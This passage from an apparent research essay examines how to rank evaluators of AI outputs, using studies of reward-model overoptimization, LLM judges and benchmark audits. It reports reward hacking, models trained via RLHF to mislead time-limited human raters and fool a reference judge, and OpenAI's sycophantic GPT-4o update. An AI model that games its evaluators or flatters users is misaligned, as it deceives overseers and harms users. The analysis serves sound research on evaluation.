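| Fine-tuned model, quality | 0.67 | 0.12 |

Trained readers may agree because they notice things that others miss, or because their programmes taught them the same taste. The human passages they judged were also written by members of their own group, which may have biased them towards the human writing. With 516 general readers, even a slight overall preference shows up clearly, so their average is meaningful despite their low agreement. Each group's average is reasonable evidence of what similar readers prefer.

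In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) compared trained writers with 131 general readers. They used the majority vote of three trained writers or five general readers on each pair.

| Share of pairs in which the majority preferred the AI passage | Trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted models, style | 28.0% | 47.3% |
| Prompted models, quality | 17.3% | 56.0% |
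| Fine-tuned model, style | 81.1% | 80.0% |
| Fine-tuned model, quality | 62.2% | 68.9% |

The two papers apparently use the same expert judgments, since the number of trained readers and their kappas match, so this one is probably not an independent replication. The experts' preference looks stronger here because it is measured by majority vote. If individual readers prefer the human passage 73% of the time, a majority of three independent readers will prefer it about 82% of the time. According to the paper's summary, general readers consistently preferred AI writing, but 56% of 150 pairs could easily be chance, and on style they slightly favored the human passages.

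The two groups also gave different reasons. General readers often praised writing that flowed well or was easy to follow, while trained readers discussed narrative voice, point of view and imagery, and quoted specific lines. One general reader complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was known for them. Disliking long sentences is a reasonable judgment of quality, but they didn't make the passage less like Wallace. The disagreement about style was therefore partly factual, while the one about quality was mostly over standards. When professional translators disagreed with crowd workers, by contrast, they could often point to a mistranslated word.

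Fine-tuning brought the judgments of trained and general readers much closer together. A program for detecting AI text flagged 97% of the prompted models' passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned model's. Before fine-tuning, trained readers tended to reject the passages that the detector scored as most likely to be AI-written, and clichés accounted for about 16% of that effect. After fine-tuning removed these signs of AI writing, trained readers also came to prefer the AI passages, but by a smaller margin than general readers. How much two groups of evaluators disagree can therefore depend on the outputs they compare.

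In later interviews, some trained writers doubted their own standards. One worried that they had looked mainly for readability and passed over more unusual writing. The evidence also covers only short imitations, and the fine-tuned passages came from a single model.

### User ratings and expert testers at OpenAI

Developers who rank evaluators by numbers may trust thousands of users over a few experts. OpenAI did this in April 2025 when it decided whether to release an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), automated tests had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test, which compares a new version with the old one, seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

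OpenAI released the update on April 24 and 25. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28 and later called the release "the wrong call".

The users in the A/B test may have reported their preferences accurately. A thumbs-up shows that a reply pleased someone at the time, but not that the advice was good for them. OpenAI had also begun using these ratings as an extra reward when training the update, so it is not surprising that users liked the result. A larger A/B test would have measured the same preference more precisely without showing whether the model was sycophantic. OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave already discouraged sycophancy, but none of the tests it ran before releasing an update measured it.

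The expert testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy either, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI does not report how often testers had similar misgivings about updates that turned out well. If they had misgivings about most updates, being right about this one would be weak evidence of good judgment.

The two possible mistakes were also not equally harmful, since ignoring a real warning exposes users to a harmful model, while acting on a false alarm only delays a good update. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. Suppose the testers' misgivings meant there was a 20% chance of a serious problem. Delaying the update would be the better choice if releasing a bad update did more than four times as much harm as delaying a good one. OpenAI could therefore have had reason to wait even if it thought the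 testers were probably wrong. It has since committed to blocking releases on the basis of such concerns, even when A/B tests look good.

### What would settle each kind of conflict

Counting how many criteria favour each evaluator does not reliably settle these conflicts, partly because evaluator A can beat B on most criteria while B beats C and C beats A. Which evidence helps settle a conflict depends on why the criteria disagree.

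A suspected factual error should be tested against evidence independent of both evaluators' opinions, such as a program's behaviour, a checked answer or a database record. It can also help to give both evaluators the same information and see whether they still disagree. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), 11 LLM judges agreed with each other 76.6% of the time on average without reference answers and 81.4% of the time with them. Most of the disagreement remained, so missing information was probably not the main cause.

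Asking evaluators to reconsider gives weaker evidence. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts reviewed their disagreements with a model on 20 questions and chose whether to keep their own verdict or switch. They often saw the model's reasoning. Experts switched more often when the question was further from their specialty. Some may have been correcting mistakes, but others may have deferred to an explanation they could not check.

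When two groups of evaluators disagree, agreement within each group can help rule out random error. For example, nine people's ratings in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) had an average correlation of 0.97, so if a judge's scores differ a lot from theirs, inconsistency among the raters is not the reason. But close agreement can reflect either a shared standard or a shared mistake. To tell these apart, researchers could ask each group to apply the other's standard. If trained writers can predict which passage general readers will find easier to follow, but still prefer the other one, the two groups want different things. Neither paper on creative writing reports such a test.

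When two groups have different standards, more accurate evaluation will not resolve the conflict. A publisher selling to the general public has good reason to consult general readers, while the organizers of a literary prize may prefer trained ones. Sometimes the evaluators have not settled on a standard. Im and his colleague agreed only 65% of the time on whether an agent had followed company policy. They then decided to judge the final result and ignore mistakes that the agent had corrected, which raised their agreement to 74%. Their kappa, which adjusts for agreement expected by chance, was still only 0.31. After they had settled the remaining cases, labeling every conversation compliant would have matched their labels about 69% of the time, more often than any of the four evaluators in Im's main comparison.

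Disagreements over which errors are worse are easier to resolve if evaluators report probabilities instead of verdicts. Two evaluators who give the same probability but different verdicts are using different cutoffs, and the person who bears the consequences can choose which cutoff to use. If evaluators only accept or reject, that person can compare their error rates instead.

The earlier payoffs can be applied to Im's sample, with 1 point for accepting a fully correct conversation and a loss of c for accepting a wrong decision. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted 44 correct conversations and 19 wrong decisions without the policy, and 15 and 2 with it. Its total scores are therefore

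- without the policy: 44 − 19c
- with the policy: 15 − 2c

The two are equal when c is about 1.7. A shop that can cheaply reverse a mistaken order might prefer the version without the policy, while an airline that loses a full fare with each forbidden cancellation might prefer the stricter one. (The exact figure would differ in ordinary use, because Im chose the sample partly to include different patterns of disagreement.)

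### When the criteria agree

Cheap evaluators often reach nearly the same verdicts as expensive ones. *One Assistant, Many Memories* (2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol to check whether responses from three AI systems met a list of written criteria. Sol agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 89.3% of judgments, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other (89.8%). Sol and every annotator also ranked the three systems in the same order. Sol had made many mistakes when judging customer-service conversations, perhaps because it had to give an overall verdict there without a list of specific things to check.

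Agreement can be even higher when evaluators only have to compare an answer with a reference. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), people and a model gave the same label to 97.5% of 3,212 answers. Some of the remaining disagreements involved long answers with several valid parts, or small differences in meaning between the answer and the reference. Most did not come from either side misreading the answer.

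Even in Im's study, the original judge, the simple rule and the benchmark's scoring gave the same verdict on 55% of conversations. They also mostly agreed when an agent had rightly refused a request. The judge and the benchmark's scoring each failed only one of 22 such refusals.

A judge can have high overall agreement and still miss the errors that matter most. When Im ran the agents without safeguards, they made forbidden writes in 11.1% of conversations. A judge that missed all of these but made no other mistakes would be right 89% of the time, about as often as Sol matched the human majority on written criteria.

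## Whether the more accurate evaluator is also harder to exploit

Developers usually measure an evaluator's accuracy on a fixed sample of outputs, such as 500 patches that existing models wrote. When they then train a model against the evaluator's score, the model produces more of whatever scores well, including kinds of output that were too rare in the sample to affect the measured accuracy. The Blackwell order doesn't account for this change, because it also compares evaluators on fixed outputs.

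Suppose half of a model's patches are good and a developer can choose between two judges. The noisy judge makes random mistakes on 10% of patches. The biased judge is wrong only about bad patches that contain a comment claiming every test passes. These make up 2% of all patches, and it gives them its highest score. The biased judge is therefore right 98% of the time, compared with 90% for the noisy one.

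Now the developer generates n patches and uses the one that the biased judge scores highest. The chosen patch is bad if any of the n patches contains the comment, which has a probability of 1 − 0.98ⁿ, or 10% for five patches, 28% for 16 and 87% for 100. A patch picked at random from those the noisy judge accepts is bad 10% of the time, regardless of n. With six or more patches, the noisy judge is therefore better, even though it is less accurate.

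Training can have the same effect. A model rewarded by the biased judge can learn to put the comment in every patch, but no model can learn to trigger the noisy judge's mistakes, because nothing in a patch predicts them. Accuracy measures how often a judge is wrong, not whether its mistakes follow a pattern that a model could learn. Buvanesh and colleagues found that many of the mistakes LLM judges make are consistent, so real judges have at least some of the biased judge's weakness.

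### The true score rises and then falls

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured how this happens in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human ratings would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true quality of a response. They used this model to choose the better response in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these choices.

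They then optimized a language model's responses against each small reward model in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning trains the language model to write high-scoring responses more often. Under both methods, the small reward model's score kept rising, while the large reward model's score rose and then fell.

The researchers measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence, which is how far the distribution of responses has moved from the original model's. For best-of-n sampling it is log n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fit the large reward model's score R:

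- Best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is zero for the original model. The coefficient α determines how much each unit of d would add if the small reward model stayed equally reliable, and β determines how quickly that benefit shrinks as d grows. Each method has its own α and β, which also depend on the small reward model. (The second curve does not hold for very small d.)

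The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β, where R is α²/4β. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the true score peaks at 1 when the developer picks from about 150 responses, and picking from more lowers the score. If a better reward model lowers β to 0.2, the peak rises to 1.25 and occurs at about 1,400 responses.

Larger reward models had a lower β under both methods. In reinforcement learning, the same α fitted every size, so all the benefit of size came from the lower β. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using data for up to 1,000 responses, and it still predicted the results well when they extended the test to 60,000.

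Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that two reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons are equally hard to exploit through optimization, whether they reached that error by being larger or by training on more data. This favours ranking evaluators by accuracy. But these reward models shared a design and learned from the same reference evaluator, so they differed mainly in how well they had learned.

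Random error alone would not explain the fall. Suppose a reward model's score is the true score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. The share of each extra point that is real is then

Var(true score) / (Var(true score) + Var(noise))

If the two variances are equal, the true score rises half as fast as the measured one but never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall they observed mainly to responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the model may keep scoring longer answers higher well after the extra length stops helping.

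The pattern can occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve found for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, with quality measured by GPT-4's comparisons.

### Human raters with a time limit

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people become less accurate in the same way. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a story of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Raters had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and raters had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run their own tests.

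The training reward did not come from these raters. For the questions, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on answers with arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, the reward was for passing the two simplest tests, because raters in a pilot study wrote only 2.4 tests per program on average.

| | Questions, reward from verdicts on arguments | Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena votes | Programs |
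|---|---|---|---|
| Change in raters' approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate, before and after training | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Share of wrong outputs that raters approved | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | up 18.3 points |

The models' actual correctness barely changed. With the first reward, raters' accuracy fell from somewhat better than guessing to worse than guessing. The trained models learned to select or invent evidence for wrong answers, and to write faulty programs that still passed the raters' tests.

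In the experiment, raters' accuracy on the original model's outputs was a poor guide to their accuracy on the trained model's. The experiment doesn't show whether more accurate raters would have been harder to exploit, because Wen and colleagues did not test a group of raters with more time. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 is a later example from ordinary use, because its training reward included user ratings.

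Later work on LLM judges suggests that helping a judge check outputs delays the problem, as the critic did in the 2026 training experiments by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues.

### Benchmark scores in selection and in training

Accuracy on a fixed sample does not reliably predict how well a reward model resists exploitation, so choosing one by its benchmark score could backfire. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, those with higher scores on RewardBench tended to produce worse language models after training.

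Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a harder benchmark in which a reward model usually has to pick the one correct response out of four. To test whether its scores predict how well a reward model selects responses, they had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 responses on tests of maths, coding, knowledge and other skills. Benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen responses.

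Reinforcement learning gave a different result. The researchers used 17 reward models to train the same language model, an early version of Tulu 3 8B that averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training.

| Reward models | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 result | Result after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tulu 3, trained on similar prompts | 50–69 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three deliberately poor ones built on Tulu 3 | 6–42 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
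| Two built on Tulu 3, trained on different prompts | 66–67 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69–73 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

(The last two columns come from different sets of tests, so they can't be compared with each other.)

The benchmark identified the very poor reward models. Among the nine in the first row, however, a gap of almost 20 points in benchmark score had no clear effect on training. The three with the highest benchmark scores were the best at selecting responses but improved the trained model by only 0.4 to 2.3 points. They came from a different branch of the same model family, since Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both descend from the same base model.

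Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model should share its lineage with the model it trains, and advise developers to copy the method behind a high-scoring reward model instead of using the reward model itself. All 17 runs started from one language model, so the size of the effect may differ for others. Something other than exploitation could also explain the poor results. Each run was scored at its best checkpoint, which would partly hide a late fall in quality, and the model may have learned very little from reward models of a different lineage.

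### Why an accurate reward model can train a model slowly

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains how a reward model can be highly accurate but of little use in training. Accuracy depends only on whether the reward model ranks responses correctly, while reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart their scores are. If the three responses that the model being trained is likely to write receive 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, in the correct order, the reward model is perfectly accurate on them but provides only a weak training signal.

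They measure this by reward variance, the variance of the scores over the responses the model is likely to write. They prove that the time needed to raise the average true score by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

(reward variance)^(−1/3)

If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time becomes ten times as long. The variance depends on what the language model tends to write, so a reward model that works well for one language model may work poorly for another.

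To test the theory, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with several reward models on the same scale, and treated another reward model as the ground truth. The table shows the reward models' accuracy on the model's own responses and on responses from UltraFeedback, an existing dataset.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy, model's own responses | Accuracy, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
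| Learned only from the model's own responses | 0.63 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned half from each source | 0.56 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Learned only from UltraFeedback | 0.31 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect order, scores squeezed together | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| The truth itself | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward model whose scores were squeezed close together improved the language model much more slowly than less accurate ones did. Early in training, optimizing for an imperfect reward model even raised the true score faster than optimizing for the true score directly. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true score correlated at 0.83 with reward variance, −0.40 with overall accuracy, and 0.94 with a combination of the two. The negative correlation means little, because there were only a few reward models and the researchers had built one of them to be accurate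 but uninformative.

These results concern speed rather than exploitation, and Razin and colleagues state that more accurate reward models are usually harder to exploit. In longer runs, the true score levelled off sooner with imperfect reward models and sometimes fell. They also prove that perfect accuracy is always best for best-of-n sampling, which uses only the order of the scores.

They found that reward models that were accurate on UltraFeedback but not on the responses of the model being trained tended to cause reward hacking. The third reward model in the table would rank first among the three imperfect ones on a benchmark of existing responses, but last on the responses it had to score in training.

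### A 4B judge and a 14B judge

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether written reasoning makes a judge safer to train against. The reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model that reasons before answering. It scored responses from 0 to 9, and the researchers used about 164,000 of these scores to train judges from the Qwen3 family. Non-reasoning judges learned to give the score directly. Reasoning judges first learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning and scores, then improved through reinforcement learning.

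The researchers measured how closely each judge agreed with the reference judge on 738 responses. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. The figures below are alpha multiplied by 100. The researchers then used the judges to train three language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps, and had the reference judge score the models' responses to 1,000 new prompts.

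| Judge | Agreement with reference | Reference score of the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, non-reasoning | 87.8 | Rises, then falls sharply |
| 14B, non-reasoning, with rubrics from the reference | 89.7 | Rises, then falls |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | Rises to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | Rises to a high level |
| 4B, reasoning, without imitating the reference | 85.1 | Rises, then falls |
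| 8B, reasoning, without imitating the reference | 86.0 | Rises, then falls |

The 14B non-reasoning judge agreed with the reference slightly more than the 4B reasoning judge did, yet of the two, only the 14B judge led to over-optimization when used for training. The two-point difference in agreement may be chance, but a developer looking at those figures would not have expected such different results. Rubrics raised the 14B judge's agreement to the highest in the table but did not prevent over-optimization.

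Among the non-reasoning judges, which ranged from 1.7B to 14B, larger ones generally led to a higher peak and a later fall, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, but every model trained with them had declined severely by the end. Penalising the models for moving far from their starting point did not prevent this. A 1.7B reasoning judge led to a higher peak and a milder fall than the non-reasoning judge of the same size, but did not prevent the fall.

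The amount of reasoning mattered too. The researchers trained three versions of the 8B judge on reasoning of different lengths.

| Reasoning effort | Average length in tokens | Agreement with reference | Result of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 79.9 | Severe over-optimization |
| Medium | 200 | 86.0 | Better, but short of high effort on average |
| High | 982 | 89.3 | High reference scores |

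Here agreement and results improved together. Across both tables, though, of the three judges with agreement of about 86, one led to high reference scores, one to over-optimization and one to something in between. The reasoning judge also did better in a smaller test where judges compared two responses instead of scoring one.

The results so far suggest that the 4B reasoning judge is the stronger one for training, despite its size and slightly lower agreement. But a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained against the 4B judge, learned to write outputs that misled the reference judge instead of giving users what they asked for. It did so consistently in the 100 outputs the researchers inspected, and rewriting the reference judge's instructions did not solve the problem. Reference scores had risen slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then quickly, which Liu and colleagues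 take as a sign that the models had found an effective strategy.

The model had therefore exploited both judges, but the reference score fell only with the 14B judge and stayed high with the 4B judge. The usual definition of over-optimization relies on the reference score, so it counts only the 14B case. A developer who ranked the judges by that score would prefer the 4B judge, even though its failure was harder to detect.

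One likely reason is that the 4B judge had learned from the reference judge's reasoning and picked up its weaknesses, so outputs that misled one also misled the other. This would explain why reasoning judges that had not imitated the reference judge led to lower scores from it. But GPT-4.1 shared the weakness even though it played no part in the training. It preferred the Llama model's outputs to Gemini 2.0 Flash's in about 90% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark.

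Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might stop holding once models could actively manipulate a reward model. Liu and colleagues' result looks like an early case of this, although it shows only that training favoured misleading outputs, not that the model intended to mislead. The same reference judge held up well as the training judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiments, where it checked answers against rubrics. An evaluator that is hard to exploit in one format can therefore be easy to exploit in another.

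### Accuracy on the outputs that training produces

One could argue that all these failures come from measuring accuracy on the wrong outputs, since an evaluator that correctly judged everything a model wrote during training would leave nothing to exploit. Razin and colleagues' results support measuring accuracy on the model's own responses, and Gao and colleagues found that better reward models allow more optimization before quality falls.

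The reply is correct about perfect accuracy, but high accuracy is not enough, because training can push a model toward the outputs its evaluator misjudges. The biased judge in the opening example was right about 98% of the model's own patches. To be safe, an evaluator must also be accurate on outputs that are rare now but that training could make common, and nobody can sample those in advance.

Collecting more comparisons before training helps very slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied how much true improvement a given amount of data can support. If M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence, the improvement grows roughly as

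√min(log M, K)

The reason is that M comparisons can involve at most 2M responses and can only help pick out the best of them. If quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the best of m responses is expected to be at most σ√(2 log m) above average. Once K exceeds about log M, the model can move further from its starting point, but the data no longer show which direction is better.

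When the amount of data limits the improvement, doubling it requires raising M to the fourth power, such as from 1,000 comparisons to a trillion. Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70B reward model as the reference, smaller reward models of 0.6B to 4B, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results and fit better than curves in which improvement grew with M or √M.

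Their proof assumes that the researchers choose which responses to compare before learning anything about their quality. Developers can do better by pausing during training, collecting verdicts on the model's latest outputs and updating the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by assuming that α and β stay the same each time. If developers split the same total distance d into k rounds, the final true score rises by

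βd log k

Each doubling of the number of rounds therefore adds the same benefit, which is largest where β is high and exploitation is worst. Gao and colleagues did not test this formula, which must fail at some point because it implies unlimited improvement from ever shorter rounds.

Every round also needs new judgments from an evaluator that the trained outputs do not mislead. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the outputs would have misled people who had only a few minutes to judge each one. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the reference judge would have given the misleading outputs high scores. A judge updated on those scores would have learned to reward the same outputs while agreeing even more closely with the reference judge.

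## Whether evaluators can be ranked without trusting one first

Researchers usually rank evaluators by how often they agree with a reference, such as an answer key, a panel of experts or a larger model. The reference always agrees with itself, so no other evaluator can score higher, even one that is more accurate. An evaluator that copies the reference's mistakes will also score higher than one that avoids them.

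### How agreement hides a better evaluator

Suppose a reference evaluator gives the right yes-or-no verdict 85% of the time, a new evaluator is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has a probability of

0.95 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.815

A study that treats the reference as correct will report that the new evaluator is 81.5% accurate. The table compares it with other evaluators.

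| Evaluator | True accuracy | Agreement with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the reference | 85% | 100% |
| Makes 10 of the reference's 15 errors per 100 outputs, plus 3 of its own | 87% | 92% |
| Perfect | 100% | 85% |
| New evaluator, independent errors | 95% | 81.5% |
| As accurate as the reference, independent errors | 85% | 74.5% |

If every evaluator's errors are independent of the reference's, agreement with the reference still ranks the evaluators correctly, because each extra point of accuracy adds 0.7 points of agreement. The ranking goes wrong when some evaluators share the reference's errors. In this example, an evaluator can score above 85% agreement only if it shares some of those errors, but researchers who don't know how accurate the reference is won't know this threshold.

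Some studies treat matching human judgment as the goal. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 LLM judges to find those that judge like typical human annotators. A judge that noticed errors most annotators miss could do worse on such a test. Li and colleagues trained a program to choose judges for each text, and counted a judge's score as good if it was close enough to a human expert's.

The reference may also be artificial. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* that some outputs have no single correct rating, but researchers often combine several people's ratings into one. They found that researchers who validate judges this way can end up choosing one that performs up to 34% worse than the judge they would choose with other methods.

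### References that auditors overturned

Benchmarks often use a test suite or an answer key as the reference evaluator. To create SWE-bench Verified in 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 coding problems, three working independently on each, and kept 500. A model's patch counts as correct if it passes tests the model can't see.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked everything they flagged. They found serious flaws in 82 of the problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required implementation details that a correct patch did not need. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description did not ask for.

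The audit had at least twice as many reviewers per problem as the original check, and they used o3's failures to decide where to look. Their expertise was much the same as the original reviewers'. The best reason to accept their verdict is that other people can check it. In one problem, the tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that isn't in the description, so a working patch that used any other name would fail. OpenAI had an interest in the result, because the flaws lowered its models' scores, but a reader doesn't need to trust OpenAI to see this mistake.

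The flawed tests also favoured models that had already seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it recalled a parameter from the software's history that the tests required but the problem description didn't mention. Like the copy in the table, a model can score well on a faulty reference by reproducing what the reference contains. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but *Separating signal from noise* reports that OpenAI later had to audit that benchmark too.

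Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, which typically take a specialist several hours each. On May 11, 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and promised a thorough human review. According to Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the June 12 update corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the benchmark. Neither notice gives the human reviewers' qualifications or the time they spent. Epoch's new verdict replaced the old one because Epoch runs the benchmark and was correcting its own work. Outsiders mostly have to trust the new verdict, since only 12 of the problems are public.

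Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions written by experts in many subjects. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the exam's original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully. FutureHouse, a research organisation, used human reviewers and AI to compare the chemistry and biology answers with published literature, and judged about 29% of them wrong or misleading.

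Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, went through the whole exam. Subject experts checked each question and answer, several frontier models tried to solve it, and other experts made the final decision. For questions that needed repair, two teams of experts independently proposed corrections. The process left 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain. (Some of the revisions changed only the explanation of an answer, which does not affect scores.)

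Some of these corrections are open to dispute. One question was about speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The task was to say what share of the draft should be accepted when the same model does both jobs. The original answer was slightly less than all of it, because the hardware does the two calculations differently and gets slightly different numbers. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to all of it, which is correct in theory. An engineer who ran the check might still see the original result, so the right answer depends on whether the question was about theory or practice.

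In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined 98 physics exam questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong. Physics PhD students read each question, the reference solution, the model's answer and a preliminary review written by an AI. They blamed the question or its answer key in 86 cases, the automatic grader in 4 and the model in 8. One answer key gave −√2 for the ratio of two quantities of the form 1 − cos θ. A cosine is never above 1, so this ratio can't be negative. The correct answer is 2 − √2.

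Other cases were less clear. Two students reviewed 84 of the questions and disagreed on 24. In 13 of those, one student blamed the benchmark and the other blamed the model. A third review settled the disagreements. The AI's preliminary review may also have swayed the students, as GPT-4's answers seem to have swayed the participants in Recchia and colleagues' study. For two other benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues used a better safeguard, asking reviewers to outline their own approach before reading the reference solution. Dropping the 86 questions raised the model's score from 47% to 79%, but dropping questions that a model failed would raise its score even if the questions were sound.

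Auditors often start with a model's failures because wrong answer keys are common there. As *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) explains, a strong model will often give the right answer to a question with a wrong key, so it appears to fail. In the earlier example, the 95% accurate evaluator disagrees with the reference on 18.5% of outputs and is right on 77% of those. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found a smaller share in one set of difficult images, where 31% to 37% of the errors made by the five most accurate vision models were on images that the study's judges considered mislabelled.

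*Jais 3* (2026), which used this shortcut to audit Arabic benchmarks, notes that it can't detect faults in questions that all the chosen models answer "correctly". Auditors who rely on it will therefore correct wrong answer keys that lower the models' scores but leave those that raise them.

### Inferring accuracy from disagreement

In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene showed how to estimate raters' error rates without knowing any of the right answers. They applied their method to anaesthetists who had each rated the same patients' fitness for surgery. The method starts with a provisional answer for each case, such as the majority rating, and uses these answers to estimate each rater's error rates. It then revises the answers, giving more weight to the raters who seem more accurate, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

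A case with three raters shows why this can work. Suppose each rater is as accurate on good outputs as on bad ones, and their errors are independent. Let s be 2 × accuracy − 1, so s is 0 for a rater who guesses and 1 for a rater who is always right. For any two raters, 2 × agreement − 1 then equals the product of their s values.

| Raters | Agreement | 2 × agreement − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 81.5% | 0.63 |
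| A and C | 72.5% | 0.45 |
| B and C | 67.5% | 0.35 |

Multiplying the values for A's two pairs and dividing by the value for the other pair leaves the square of A's s:

s(A) = √(0.63 × 0.45 / 0.35) = 0.9

A is therefore right 95% of the time. The same calculation gives 85% for B and 75% for C. If B had been the reference evaluator, measuring agreement with B could not have shown that A was better, but adding C makes this possible. The square root could also be −0.9, which would mean all three raters are usually wrong, so the method must assume they do better than chance.

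Independence is a much stronger assumption. Suppose B and C have the same accuracy as before but are both wrong on 10% of outputs, instead of the 3.75% expected from independent errors. They now agree on 80% of outputs, and the calculation gives A an accuracy of 84% and B an accuracy of 96%, which reverses their order. The correlated errors that Kohli found among LLM judges make this a serious risk.

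Related statistical models can identify wrong labels in addition to weak raters. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) flagged benchmark items whose labels did not fit the pattern of many models' answers. Of these, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. Agreement with a reference's known mistakes can also reveal that an evaluator has learned to copy the reference. One reward model agreed with the wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers, which suggests that it had trained on the benchmark or that its developers had tuned it to do well there.

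### Scoring by shared information

Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, score an evaluator by how much its responses reveal about another evaluator's responses, which need not be especially good. Their measure is mutual information. If X and Y are the two evaluators' responses, it is

I(X; Y) = Σ Pr(x, y) log [Pr(x, y) / (Pr(x) Pr(y))]

The score is zero if knowing one response doesn't help predict the other. Xu and colleagues prove that an evaluator higher in the Blackwell order scores at least as high, apart from errors in estimating the probabilities. This is because the lower evaluator's responses are a garbling of the higher one's, and garbling can't add information about what somebody else wrote.

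A developer can use the proof to show that a reference is not the best evaluator. Suppose half of all outputs are good and the developer has two reviewers, each right 85% of the time with independent errors. They share 0.18 bits of information with each other, while an independent evaluator that is right 95% of the time shares 0.31 bits with either. If the reviewers ranked at least as high as this evaluator, they would share at least as much information with each other as they do with it. They share less, so they do not rank that high.

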